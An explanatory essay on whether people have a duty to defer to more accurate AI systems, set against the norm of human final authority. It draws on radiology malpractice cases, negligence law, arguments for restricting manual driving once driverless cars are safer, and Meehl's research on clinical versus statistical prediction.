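# The duty to defer to better AI and its conflict with human final authority

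## Two rival norms about who should have the last word

Many people believe that a human should make the decisions that matter or be able to reverse them. This norm is called human final authority. As AI systems have overtaken people at some tasks, a rival norm has emerged, the duty to use AI, under which it is a moral or legal failing to decline a system that is safer or more accurate. The two norms conflict mainly in medicine and driving, where errors injure and kill, and in negligence law, under which courts decide when a careless person must pay for harm.

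In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues wrote a hypothetical case for mock jurors. A 50-year-old patient comes to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctor is considering t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen a brain bleed, so the patient first has a CT scan. An AI system flags the scan as abnormal. The radiologist sees the flag, looks at the images and reports no bleeding, although there is a bleed. The patient gets the drug, the bleed worsens, and the brain damage is irreversible. The patient sues. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the medical facts more fully.

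A supporter of human final authority can accept that the radiologist misread the scan, perhaps carelessly, and still think that disagreeing with the machine was part of the job. A supporter of the duty to use AI thinks the disagreement itself was the fault, because the radiologist set aside a warning from a system that reads scans better.

### Human final authority and the reasons for it

Doctors' organisations have put the norm in its clearest form. The World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) calls for a "physician-in-the-loop": a licensed physician must review AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they shape care. Clinicians and patients should be able to override the AI's recommendations, and patients should be able, where feasible, to ask for a human-only assessment. The association also opposes making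 AI use a condition of a doctor's licence or payment. (It does allow that AI may work independently on some well-defined tasks "under human accountability", which sits awkwardly with physician review of every output.)

Lawmakers have moved the same way. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to disregard, override or reverse an output in any particular situation. Legislators have postponed this requirement to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review.

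A related idea, the right to a human decision, is older. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* (2023) traces it to a French data law of 1978. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, distinguishes three versions of different strength: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out of AI decision-making, and a right to keep AI out of certain decisions entirely. Only the right to contest is human final authority in the strict sense, which gives a person the last word but does not require excluding AI from the decision.

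The most common reason for giving humans the last word is accountability. The philosopher Trystan Goetze, in the Blog of the APA's *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), starts from a 1979 IBM slide which said that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. A person who decides badly can be questioned, corrected and punished. On the usual philosophical account, someone is responsible for an outcome only if they controlled what caused it and were in a position to know what they were doing. When a system decides on its own, by a process nobody can predict, perhaps no human meets either condition, a problem philosophers call the responsibility gap. Accuracy does not close the gap, because even a very accurate system sometimes errs, and then somebody has to answer for the error. Goetze proposes that a system's developers and users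 take responsibility for its decisions by explaining them, apologising and repairing the harm. If that works, accountability still requires a person who answers for the decision, but that person need not have made it.

A different sort of reason for giving humans the last word is that they can consider context a system misses. Goetze imagines a loan applicant who could tell a human adviser that they are a student but can't tell a system that doesn't take this information as input. Similarly, a radiologist has to fit a flagged region into the wider clinical picture. This reason depends on what current systems take in, so it weakens as they take in more.

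Another argument is that people are owed a decision-maker who can answer to them. Shany finds that the concerns behind the laws include people being excluded from the decision and suffering the indignity of being treated as a "data shadow". Susienka argues in *Philosophy of AI* that even accurate and unbiased AI would leave something out, because a person sentenced to life in prison, or refused cover for life-saving treatment, deserves someone who bears the moral weight of the decision. Better accuracy doesn't refute this argument, but the argument doesn't establish how much accuracy is worth giving up to have such a decision-maker.

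### The duty to use AI

Suppose an AI system would cause fewer injuries than the person now doing a task. Under the rival norm, anyone who knows this and still keeps the person in charge needs a reason good enough to justify the extra expected injuries. Habit and professional pride are not good enough reasons. Neither is the objection that the AI makes mistakes, since the person makes more.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq used a version of that answer to argue against a right to a human decision. He considered four possible grounds for such a right in decisions by the state: overall accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and hearing reasons, the poor quality of machine reasoning, and harm to society at large. He concluded that none of them justifies the right in general, and proposed a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead.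 *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024), published in The Regulatory Review, sums up the idea that the remedy for flawed machines is better machines. Huq's argument removes one excuse for refusing to use AI, the claim that people have a general right to a human decision, but he does not go as far as a duty to use it, and he would keep machines away from decisions that depend on ethical judgment.

The norm now appears in the medical trade press. *Tech at warp speed* (Physicians Practice, 2026) warns doctors that not using AI could eventually count as negligent, and that relying on it without proper validation may count as careless. In the article, the law professor David Simon says that much depends legally on how widely a specialty has adopted the technology.

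### Blame and liability

Both positions are norms in the social scientist's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norms as a group's rules about what is appropriate, required or forbidden, kept in place by social pressure and sanctions. One doctor's private belief that colleagues ought to use AI becomes a norm only when the colleagues expect it of each other and think less of those who refuse.

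Moral blame is an attitude, such as resentment or a loss of respect, that anyone can hold, while liability in negligence is a legal obligation to compensate the injured person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts* describes most of the conduct rules in this area of law as continuous with familiar moral ideas, so blame and liability often go together, but either can occur without the other. A driver who switches off a safety system and happens to hit nobody owes no damages, though the passengers may still be furious. An inexperienced doctor who did their honest best may have to pay damages even if nobody thinks they are a bad person.

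*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being blameworthy from the milder condition of being answerable, which means that others may demand one's reasons. Someone who gives a good enough justification has answered, and is presumed to deserve no further blame. Much of the dispute over AI is about who has to give reasons, and when.

### Consulting, following and stepping aside

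"You should use the better system" can mean at least three things, and they differ greatly in what they leave to the human.

The weakest form of the duty to defer is a *duty to consult*, which requires professionals to obtain the AI's output but leaves them free to decide. A hospital might require its radiologists to run every emergency head scan through a detection system before signing the report. This is compatible with human final authority because the professional gains information without losing any power. It does conflict with a patient's right to an assessment made only by humans, but that right goes beyond having a human make the final decision.

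Under a *duty to follow*, the professional must act on the output or justify departing from it. A radiologist could still report "no bleeding" against the flag, but would have to point to a reason, such as an artefact in the image that the system had mistaken for blood. A driver who took the wheel back from an automated system would need a comparable reason, such as a police officer waving traffic the other way. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026), the legal scholar Amelie Berz argues for a conditional form of this duty in medicine, under which departing from a tool's output calls for a clinically reasoned explanation once a recognised body has endorsed the tool and the doctor can interpret the output in clinical terms.

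Doctors can still override the AI here, meaning act against its output, but this power is weaker because they have to defend a decision only when it disagrees with the AI. A doctor with a real doubt that is hard to put into words therefore has a reason to go along. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, describes the pressure on radiologists in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*: "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you."

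Under a *duty to step aside*, the strongest grade, the human should no longer take part in the decision. The AI's reading of the scan would go straight to the treating doctor, and no radiologist could change it. The law would bar people from driving wherever automated cars operate. This ends human final authority over the individual decision. People might keep authority over whether the system is used, since a hospital could still withdraw it later, but that would not help a patient whose scan it had already misread.

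The radiologist in the stroke case had consulted the AI, so the patient's lawyer can't succeed by arguing that they failed to use it. The lawyer must argue either that the radiologist should have followed the AI's flag or that they read the scan carelessly, which are different accusations.

### What negligence requires

A negligence claim requires that the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the injury, and that the law compensates that kind of harm. In English law, which Berz describes, the claimant must prove that breach and causation are each more likely than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities.

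Duty and harm are easy to establish in the stroke patient's case. Radiologists owe care to the people whose scans they read, and irreversible brain damage is plainly harm. Causation is harder because the patient was bleeding before anyone gave the drug, so it depends on how much of the damage a correct report would have prevented.

Both norms bear on breach, which a court finds when conduct falls below the standard of care the law requires. A wrong answer alone does not establish breach. For a professional, the standard is the care of an ordinarily competent member of the profession. It is objective, so sincerity and inexperience generally do not lower it. Courts often set it by looking at what members of the profession ordinarily do, so it can change as practice does. English courts accept a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion supports, provided that opinion has a logical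 basis. The standard rests on weighing the likelihood and seriousness of harm against the burden of avoiding it and the usefulness of the activity.

On that reasoning, the radiologist could lose without any duty to follow AI. A second look at a flagged scan is a small burden compared with the harm that may result from missing a bleed before t-PA. A court could find that a competent radiologist would have looked again, yet still hold that the decision after that look was the radiologist's to make.

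### What it means for an AI to be better

Statistical superiority means fewer errors, or less harm, than human decision-makers on average over many cases. It does not mean being right whenever the two disagree. *Deep Learning System Boosts Radiologist Detection of Intracranial Hemorrhage* cites estimates that put radiologists' errors and discrepancies at 3 to 5 percent, so imagine a radiologist who misreads 40 of 1,000 scans and an AI system that misreads 20 of the same scans. The question each time is simply whether there is a bleed. The results might overlap like this (the figures are invented):

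| Who reads the scan correctly | Scans |
|---|---:|
| Both | 948 |
| Only the AI | 32 |
| Only the radiologist | 12 |
| Neither | 8 |

The AI makes half as many errors as the radiologist, but the radiologist is right about 12 patients whom the AI gets wrong. The two disagree on 44 scans, and the AI is right on 32 of them, or 73 percent. The hospital gets 20 errors if it always follows the AI and 40 if the radiologist overrides the AI at every disagreement.

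Selective overriding can beat both. Suppose the radiologist overrides on 15 scans, correctly on 10 and wrongly on 5. Ten of the AI's errors disappear and five new ones take their place, which leaves 15. In general, overriding reduces the number of errors only if more than half of the overrides are correct. Superior accuracy therefore doesn't settle whether a human should have the last word; that depends on whether the human can tell the 12 scans from the 32. (The table also assumes that each reads the scan alone. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that a mistaken AI can lead radiologists into errors they would not otherwise have made.)

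Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. A missed bleed can lead a doctor to give a dangerous drug, and a false alarm can lead a doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs. If the AI's 20 errors were mostly missed bleeds and the radiologist's 40 were mostly false alarms, the AI might do more harm despite making fewer errors, so anyone who calls a system superior has to specify the measure they are using.

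The same figures also matter for causation when a doctor never ran the system. Of the 40 scans that this radiologist misreads, the AI reads 32 correctly, so there is an 80 percent chance that its output would have been right. That seems to satisfy the balance of probabilities, but Berz points out that courts have been reluctant to accept a statistical association as a substitute for proof about the particular case, and that an AI better than the average doctor may not be better than the doctor being sued.

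## The case that driving, or blocking self-driving cars, becomes wrong

The boldest argument for a duty to defer to better AI concerns driving. Every driver endangers pedestrians, cyclists and other motorists, who have no say in who drives. Some philosophers argue that if a driverless car would endanger these people less, a person who insists on driving wrongs them. Companies that keep selling cars with steering wheels and governments that keep driverless cars off the road face similar accusations. These accusations need different premises, so someone could accept one and reject the others.

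### Drivers

Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard, philosophers at Monash University in Australia, made the argument in 2017. It runs roughly like this:

1. People may risk their own lives, but they have a much weaker right to risk the lives of others who haven't consented.
2. On the road, such a risk is acceptable only if people reasonably need to take it to get the benefits of motor travel, meaning transport and convenience. (Sparrow and Howard see this attitude in the strong public support for drunk-driving laws.)
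3. Once driverless cars pose less risk to others than human drivers do, nobody needs to take the wheel to get those benefits.
4. So taking the wheel will be wrong, and the law should eventually forbid it.

Sparrow and Howard argue that a human driver will be "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot" once self-driving cars meet certain conditions, mainly safety. They mean cars that need no human supervision, because they expect anyone supervising a nearly perfect car to stop paying attention.

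Bhargava and Berkey, in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, object that Sparrow and Howard barely argue for the comparison, and they supply an argument of their own. They set four conditions. Driverless cars must be as easy to get as ordinary cars, cost about the same, be about as good at getting people where they want to go, and put others at less risk of death and injury. If all four hold, the argument goes:

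1. If two ways of pursuing a goal are equally available, about equally effective and about equally costly, people must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury.
2. Driving puts others at significantly higher risk than riding in a driverless car.
3. A driverless car serves the purposes of car travel at least as well.
4. So once driverless cars are readily available at a comparable cost, people must not drive themselves.

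The argument depends mostly on premise 1, and drunk driving is the evidence for it. Bhargava and Berkey think drunk driving is wrong because it adds a risk to others that the driver could avoid with only a modest burden, by finding a sober driver or waiting a few hours. Switching to a driverless car would be even less of a burden, because the passenger could still leave at any time and travel door to door. Anyone who condemns drunk driving for this reason should therefore condemn ordinary driving once the four conditions hold. The argument doesn't require ordinary driving to be as dangerous as drunk driving, because they think even a risk 5 or 10 percent higher is significant when it falls on a large population.

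On this account, driving isn't wrong in itself. *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, which applies a similar principle to meat-eating, describes manual driving as wrong only if a less harmful alternative exists. The duty therefore varies from person to person. Someone renting a car for a road trip, who could get a driverless one for the same price, would do wrong by renting an ordinary one. Someone who already owns an ordinary car and can't afford to replace it may keep driving. Hardly anyone has a duty to stop yet, since even Waymo, the leading American operator, sells rides in certain cities rather than cars that people can take anywhere.

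The principle does rule out some choices today, though. Bhargava and Berkey imagine a person who owns both a Hummer and a smaller car and is about to drive through an area full of pedestrians. They say it is wrong to take the Hummer if either vehicle would serve the person's purpose.

Bhargava and Berkey argue that people who must choose the safer means of travel may often still drive when they could take the train, because timetables, crowding and longer journeys often make public transport less effective and more than modestly more burdensome. This keeps the argument from condemning most of today's drivers, but it also weakens the later duty to switch to self-driving cars, because someone who has to wait forty minutes for a robotaxi could claim the same exemption.

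Bhargava and Berkey are less accommodating to people who enjoy driving. They argue that giving up this pleasure is a modest sacrifice, and that nobody would excuse drunk driving because the driver had enjoyed the wine. Enthusiasts could still drive on private roads and race tracks. They accept the awkward implication that driving on public roads purely for fun is often wrong already.

Careful drivers have a better objection. Sparrow and Howard acknowledge that a small share of drivers, who are young or reckless, cause most road deaths, so a driverless car could be safer than the average driver without being safer than most drivers. To use invented figures, if 90 careful drivers have 5 crashes each and 10 reckless drivers have 55 each over the same distance, the average is 10. A driverless car that has 8 crashes is safer than that average, but a careful driver who switched to it would put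 other people at more risk. Sparrow and Howard reply that engineers will soon close the gap between the average driver and the best one, and that governments should in any case try to minimise total deaths. Their reply may justify a government policy, but it doesn't show that careful drivers do anything wrong by driving before that gap closes.

Reed, in *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments*, describes the arrival of autonomous cars on the freeway as an experiment that few people have agreed to join. But few people agreed to be at risk from human drivers either, and if people consented to neither risk, the smaller one is easier to defend. Consent matters more for people whom the duty would require to ride in self-driving cars. *When Safer Than Average Human Drivers* lists five factors that affect whether a risk is morally acceptable: informed consent, voluntary acceptance, the balance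 of benefits and risks, the availability of safer alternatives, and a just distribution. A robotaxi ride satisfies the first two if the passenger knows the risks and chooses it, but not if the law forces a driver to take it, even if it is safer than driving.

### Sellers and bans

Sparrow and Howard think it is unethical to sell driverless cars while they are less safe than human drivers. Once driverless cars are safer, selling cars that people can drive becomes wrong instead. They expect injured people to sue drivers who took the wheel of a car that could have driven itself, and then to sue the manufacturers for including manual controls. In American product liability law, courts can weigh a design's dangers against its usefulness, and a manual option would at some point fail that test.

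Bhargava and Berkey argue that managers at car manufacturers should leave out manual driving modes before any court requires it, even if some customers would pay extra for them. If one firm offers a manual mode for people who like driving, its competitors will feel pressure to offer one too, and fewer people will get the safety benefits of self-driving cars.

None of these philosophers expects the state to ban driving as soon as driverless cars become safer. Sparrow and Howard think the obstacle is largely political, since people keep their cars for about a decade and some are attached to them. They suggest banning the manufacture of cars with manual controls after a certain date, or making it illegal to drive a car manually on public roads if it can drive itself. Bhargava and Berkey think an immediate ban would also be unfair to people who can't afford a new car. They would ban the production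 and sale of new ordinary cars for public roads, but let people keep using and trading old ones for a time. Until driverless and ordinary cars cost about the same, governments could offer tax credits or buybacks, or put extra taxes on ordinary cars.

Bhargava and Berkey defend the sales ban by comparing it to compulsory vaccination. An unvaccinated person can infect others and makes it harder for the population to reach herd immunity, where enough people are immune to protect even the unvaccinated. Driverless cars may have a similar collective benefit, because they can coordinate with each other but not with human drivers. Bhargava and Berkey cite estimates from a European Commission report that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10 percent of cars, 9,600 at 50 percent and 21,700 at 90 percent. By those figures, each extra percentage point would save about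 210 lives a year between 10 and 50 percent, and about 300 between 50 and 90. The last people to give up driving would therefore be delaying the part of the change that saves the most lives.

The benefits may not arrive in that order. Jonathan Slotkin, an American neurosurgeon who campaigns for driverless cars, said in NHPR's *Why one trauma doctor sees self-driving cars as a 'public health breakthrough'* that early adoption may bring disproportionately large benefits. He gave a hypothetical example in which 30 percent adoption cuts deaths by 40 percent. If he is right, there is more reason to allow driverless cars on the road but less reason to force the last holdouts to use them, because most of the benefit would come without the holdouts.

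Bhargava and Berkey think a ban on ordinary cars would be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination. They argue that the ban wouldn't force anyone to accept an injection, and that a passenger in a driverless car faces only a lower level of the risk they already faced as a driver, whereas a vaccine carries small risks of its own. The first argument is sound, but the second is doubtful because driverless cars also make mistakes that an attentive person would probably avoid. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, mentions a Waymo that misclassified wet concrete as road and sank into it, and several that drove onto stretches of highway closed for construction.

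In 2022, the philosopher William Ratoff made the most direct argument against a ban, defending a right to drive. He starts from John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which he takes to mean that the state may forbid an activity only if it violates someone's rights. He agrees that people have a right not to be exposed to unnecessary risks, but only when those risks are significant. Someone who runs on the pavement despite having a treadmill at home creates a slight, unnecessary risk of knocking over a pedestrian, but nobody thinks the runner has violated the pedestrian's rights.

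Ratoff then compares two drivers. Let X be the risk that a drive poses to other people, and Y the smaller risk that the same trip would pose in a driverless car. Someone who drives for fun instead of staying in to watch television adds a risk of X. Someone who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only X − Y. If the first driver violates nobody's rights, neither does the second, and the state may not stop either.

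Bhargava and Berkey would reject the starting point, since they think the drive for fun is often wrong too. Another problem is that Ratoff thinks the state may ban drunk driving but has trouble explaining why. He cites American figures for 2014 that work out at about one death for every 93 million miles, so a ten-mile drive has roughly a one in nine million chance of killing anyone, including the driver. If alcohol made a driver, say, ten times as dangerous, the chance would still be only about one in a million. Ratoff's threshold for a significant risk has to fall between the risks of the sober and drunk trips, and he doesn't say where. He also concedes that even if he is right about the law, people might still have a moral duty to use driverless cars.

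In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) reject the idea that the risk of driving is too small to matter, arguing that people don't accept risks of this size from others without some form of compensation. They conclude that once driverless cars are significantly safer, the law should ban manually driven cars from regular traffic. They expect car lovers to resist, and propose a way to reconcile the ban with the widespread fondness for driving.

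### Governments that delay

The argument against a government that blocks driverless cars is that it stops people from choosing a safer car and that some of them die as a result, even though the government doesn't kill them directly. This argument requires fewer conditions than the argument for a duty not to drive. Blocking driverless cars would lead to deaths if they were safer where they ran, even if they were expensive and available in only a few cities.

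In 2017, when driverless cars were still largely experimental, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, compared allowing the cars once they were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer. They tested hundreds of combinations of assumptions, including how fast the cars would improve and spread. Allowing the cars earlier saved more lives over the long run in every combination, and in many the difference was more than half a million lives.

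Introducing driverless cars early saves few people at first, but it can save many more later, because more of the cars are on the road by the time they become much safer. The lives saved in a year are roughly the deaths that would otherwise occur, times the share of miles that driverless cars cover, times the reduction in risk. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If driverless cars covered a tenth of all miles and reduced risk by 10 percent, they would save about 400 lives a year. If they covered half of all miles and reduced risk by 90 percent, they would save about 18,000.

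This works only if the public tolerates the early crashes. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a woman whom a hit-and-run driver had thrown into its path and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its report to federal regulators. California suspended its driverless permits, and General Motors later wound the company down, as Slotkin recounts. A company that starts early and handles a crash badly can set the technology back.

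Slotkin made the best-known version of the charge in a New York Times essay in December 2025. The security expert Bruce Schneier quotes its central passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. Researchers sometimes stop a medical trial early because the benefit is already so clear that "it would be unethical to continue giving anyone a placebo". Slotkin thinks Waymo's record of far fewer serious crashes than human drivers is a similar result, and that public health therefore requires expanding the use of driverless cars quickly.

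Schneier remarks that the essay reads as if Waymo had paid for it, but he finds both its argument and an opposing one from a forthcoming book compelling. The book, *Driving Intelligence: The Green Book*, also relies on drug trials. It argues that if a new drug had been linked to as many deaths and injuries as autonomous vehicles, someone would surely have halted the trial and investigated. It adds that a drug company can't excuse deaths in a cancer trial by saying that people would have died of cancer anyway.

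Several of his readers disagreed. They replied that researchers compare deaths among patients who get the drug with deaths among those who don't, and that a trial can succeed even if some treated patients die. They are right on that point, because a count of deaths involving driverless cars means little without an estimate of the deaths human drivers would have caused over the same miles. But the book's author has a fair complaint about oversight, since a drug trial has rules and an independent board that can stop it.

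The trial analogy also depends on strong evidence of benefit, and deaths are too rare to provide it quickly. *Driving to safety*, a 2016 paper whose abstract Schneier reproduces, calculated that driverless cars would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. A cautious government that waits for this evidence before allowing the cars on the road would keep them from driving the miles needed to produce it.

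The placebo analogy supports a duty on governments to let people use driverless cars, but even with perfect evidence it would not show that anyone must stop driving. When researchers end a trial because the drug works, they stop withholding it, but they don't force patients to take it. A duty to stop driving needs a further premise, such as Bhargava and Berkey's principle about risk to others.

Some campaigners blur this distinction. Daniel Kraft, a doctor, told Hospitalogy (2026), a health industry newsletter, that Congress should create a board with the power to stop unsafe trials of autonomous vehicles, and to stop the "human-driver placebo arm" once the vehicles' benefit is overwhelming. Taken literally, ending the placebo arm would mean stopping people from driving.

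The open letter that Kraft signed in May 2026 asks for much less. Slotkin and Eric Topol, a cardiologist and author, organised it, and the 20 founding signatories included trauma surgeons, emergency doctors, nurses and Richard Carmona, a former US surgeon general. Doximity's *An Open Letter from the Medical Community on America’s Road Deaths* gives their requests, which they addressed to the president, Congress, the federal road safety agency and state and local leaders:

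- Every operator of autonomous vehicles should have to report its crash rates per mile and where its cars drive, with independent audits against police, insurance and medical records.
- Federal statistics should list road deaths as a separate cause of death, instead of including them under unintentional injuries.
- States and cities, including the five places that the signatories accuse of blocking or trying to block driverless cars, should replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules that allow the cars where the data supports it.
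- Governments should plan for the people who drive for a living and may lose their jobs.

The signatories write that they are "not asking anyone to surrender their keys". They criticize governments and do not discuss the ethics of driving. The first request also addresses a weakness in their case, that the evidence comes from one company. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* reports that Waymo employees wrote the peer-reviewed study the letter relies on.

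According to Axios, Slotkin is chief medical officer for strategy and growth at Geisinger, a Pennsylvania health system, and a co-founder of Scrub Capital, which invests in young healthcare companies. He says that nobody is paying him or Topol for their advocacy and that neither has a financial interest in any autonomous vehicle company.

Others have made the accusation more bluntly, as in Reason's article *The war on self-driving cars will kill people* (2026). Zipper (2026), a sceptic writing for Bloomberg, complains that boosters treat any regulation that slows the cars' deployment as if it were killing people.

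Blocking driverless cars causes deaths only in comparison with what a government would otherwise do, and governments have other ways to prevent deaths. Sparrow and Howard admit that the law already tolerates far more risk than it would under lower speed limits. Slotkin himself reports that Helsinki, which lowered its limits gradually over decades, had no road deaths in the year to July 2025. A government that blocked driverless cars but copied Helsinki might save more lives than one that welcomed them and did nothing else. The signatories reply that driverless cars should come on top of such measures. That is fair, but then a government that neglects speed limits is open to the same criticism as one that blocks driverless cars.

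Conner (2026), in *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, challenges the comparison with human drivers instead. He would hold driverless cars to the standard of commercial aviation, which has almost no passenger deaths in a typical year. Kalra and Groves's model suggests that waiting for cars that good would lead to many additional deaths. But a government could allow the cars on the road early and still investigate every serious crash as strictly as a plane crash.

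Slotkin's view of drivers has been less clear than his view of governments. In the NHPR interview, the presenter, Ailsa Chang, said she wanted a human to be able to intervene in risky situations, and asked whether that was illogical. He called it a natural tendency, but compared it to the confidence of people who think they can drive after two drinks. The following month he was in a Waymo when it stopped behind a construction dumpster and stayed there after the light turned green. He writes in his July 2026 essay that he wondered whether he had been too certain.

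In the same essay he says his New York Times piece argued that resistance to driverless cars was an ethical failure that caused deaths. He now attributes much of that resistance to fear and to people's tendency to think they drive better than average, and he wants companies to work on making passengers feel safe. As a warning, he mentions that in 1974 American regulators required a device that stopped a car from starting until the people in front had buckled their seatbelts. It worked, but drivers hated it so much that Congress outlawed it within a year.

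Yet he ends the essay by predicting that driving will become a choice, "and one you'll have to explain". People could still drive, so this is milder than a duty to step aside. It is closer to a duty to follow, under which anyone who declines the machine has to give a reason.

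## The case that ignoring a more accurate medical prediction is unethical

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started a dispute among psychologists over whether experts may ignore a better predictor with his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He compared two ways of using facts about a person to predict, for example, whether a patient will recover or a parolee will reoffend. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks the facts over, perhaps with colleagues, while in statistical prediction a formula or table combines them in the same way every time.

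The dispute is only about how to combine the facts. Experts can still gather them, and a formula can use a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn.

### What the comparisons found

Meehl found about 20 studies that had compared predictions made by a formula with predictions made by experts. He later reviewed the field again with William Grove. Their 1996 paper, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in all the early studies.

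A 1941 study covered 343 patients who received electroshock therapy for schizophrenia. Psychiatrists met before the treatment and predicted how each patient would do. The researcher, Wittman, rated each patient on 30 items and combined the ratings with fixed weights. Wittman's scale was right for roughly 81 percent of the patients, compared with roughly 45 percent for the psychiatrists. Many of the 30 items were vague impressions of the kind psychiatrists formed anyway, so the scale probably did better because of how it combined them.

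In 1989 Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust reported in the journal Science that statistical prediction had matched or beaten experts in virtually all of nearly 100 studies. Grove and Meehl then analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour, counting one method as better only if the gap was sizable, such as 60 percent correct against 50. Formulas did better in 64 studies, experts did better in 8, and the two did about equally well in the other 64. The experts had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. Grove and Meehl had hoped to find areas where experts do better, but the 8 studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common.

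Grove and other colleagues published the full analysis in 2000 as *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, and its results favour formulas a little less strongly. Formulas were about 10 percent more accurate on average. They substantially outperformed experts in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, and experts substantially outperformed them in 6 to 16 percent. The 1996 count matches the figures most favourable to formulas, 47 and 6 percent.

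Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg built a formula to imitate each of 29 clinicians who had used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. Every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It weighted the evidence roughly as the clinician did, but applied those weights the same way each time.

Parole boards, admissions committees and psychiatric teams make thousands of predictions a day that can deprive people of their freedom or careers. Grove and Meehl write that using the "less efficient" of two procedures for such decisions is "not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". By "efficient" they mean more than accurate. Elsewhere in the article they describe a more efficient method as one more likely to benefit the person, and they count ties in the formula's favour because formulas are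 usually cheaper. Robert Holt, who had criticised Meehl's position for decades, had already agreed in 1986 that clinicians who still thought they could predict anything better than a suitably programmed computer were being foolish and at times unethical.

In *Credentialed Persons, Credentialed Knowledge*, Meehl thought it unethical for psychologists to pretend that clinical experience is enough and that they don't need quantitative research on their methods. An expert who never checks how often their predictions come true can be guilty of this even where no better formula exists.

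None of these studies can show that a particular AI system outperforms today's doctors. That requires separate tests, and if a system passes them, Grove and Meehl's moral argument applies to it as much as to a formula from 1941.

### The broken leg

Meehl also came up with the best-known reason for overruling a formula. Suppose a formula gives an 84 percent probability that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday. A researcher then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, but anyone who knows about the professor's injury should ignore the formula. Doctors often know things about a patient that a system doesn't, and any of them might be a good reason to overrule its prediction.

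Grove and Meehl reply that overriding a formula helps only if the expert is usually right when the two disagree, which is also true of the radiologist who overrides an AI. Experts who were usually right in such cases would be more accurate than the formula overall, and the studies show that they aren't. Grove and Meehl think people remember the errors they could have prevented by overriding the formula but forget the ones they would have introduced.

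A real broken leg is also unusual evidence, because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows how it affects a person's plans for the evening. A psychiatrist's feeling that a patient has begun to improve is much less certain. The feeling may be mistaken, and even a real improvement may not affect the outcome.

The arithmetic has a gap, which Grove and Meehl acknowledge. Many disagreements have nothing to do with special facts, because the expert has merely weighed the same evidence less consistently. These cases could hide a smaller group of good overrides. Suppose an expert and a formula disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions (the figures are invented):

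| Reason for the disagreement | Cases | Expert right | Formula right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The expert knows a special fact | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| The expert weighs the same facts differently | 80 | 28 | 52 |
| All disagreements | 100 | 42 | 58 |

The formula is right 58 times and the expert 42, but someone who followed the formula except in the 20 special cases would be right 66 times. Grove and Meehl suggest teaching experts to override the formula only when the evidence is as clear as a cast, though in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether such overrides work. If they do, the argument supports a duty to follow the formula but not a duty to step aside, because stepping aside would prevent the doctor from mentioning the cast.

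Philosophers disagree about what it means to defer to an authority. On one view, the authority's verdict replaces a person's own reasons. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends an alternative, the total evidence view, under which an AI's verdict is one piece of evidence to weigh with the rest. A doctor who follows this view would consider evidence that the AI's prediction left out, along with how often they have wrongly believed that a case was an exception.

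Another way to catch doctors who wrongly treat a patient as an exception to the AI's prediction is to ask a colleague. David Luxton, a psychiatry researcher, describes one such proposal in *AI decision-support*. The AI gives a second opinion after the doctor's, and if the two differ, another doctor gives a third. A person still decides, but one doctor's hunch is no longer enough to overrule the AI. The colleague may make the same mistake as the first doctor, though, and in an emergency there may be no colleague to ask.

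### The doctor's duty to the patient

Grove and Meehl were writing about anyone who makes predictions about people. Doctors have an additional obligation, because they have undertaken to act in their patients' interests. This gives the argument for medical AI the following steps:

1. A doctor must act in the patient's interests, which includes using the best information reasonably available.
2. Accuracy is a large part of what makes medical information good, since a wrong diagnosis often leads to the wrong treatment.
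3. For some question about this patient, an available AI system is more accurate than the doctor.
4. So a doctor who withholds the system, or prefers their own less accurate judgment, fails the patient unless something else outweighs the loss.

The interview study *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers on the Use of AI Tools in the Context of Good Decision-Making When Detecting Melanoma* says that it would be unethical for clinicians to prefer a source they know to be less accurate. Once they regard the AI as the expert, they will find it hard to justify ignoring its advice.

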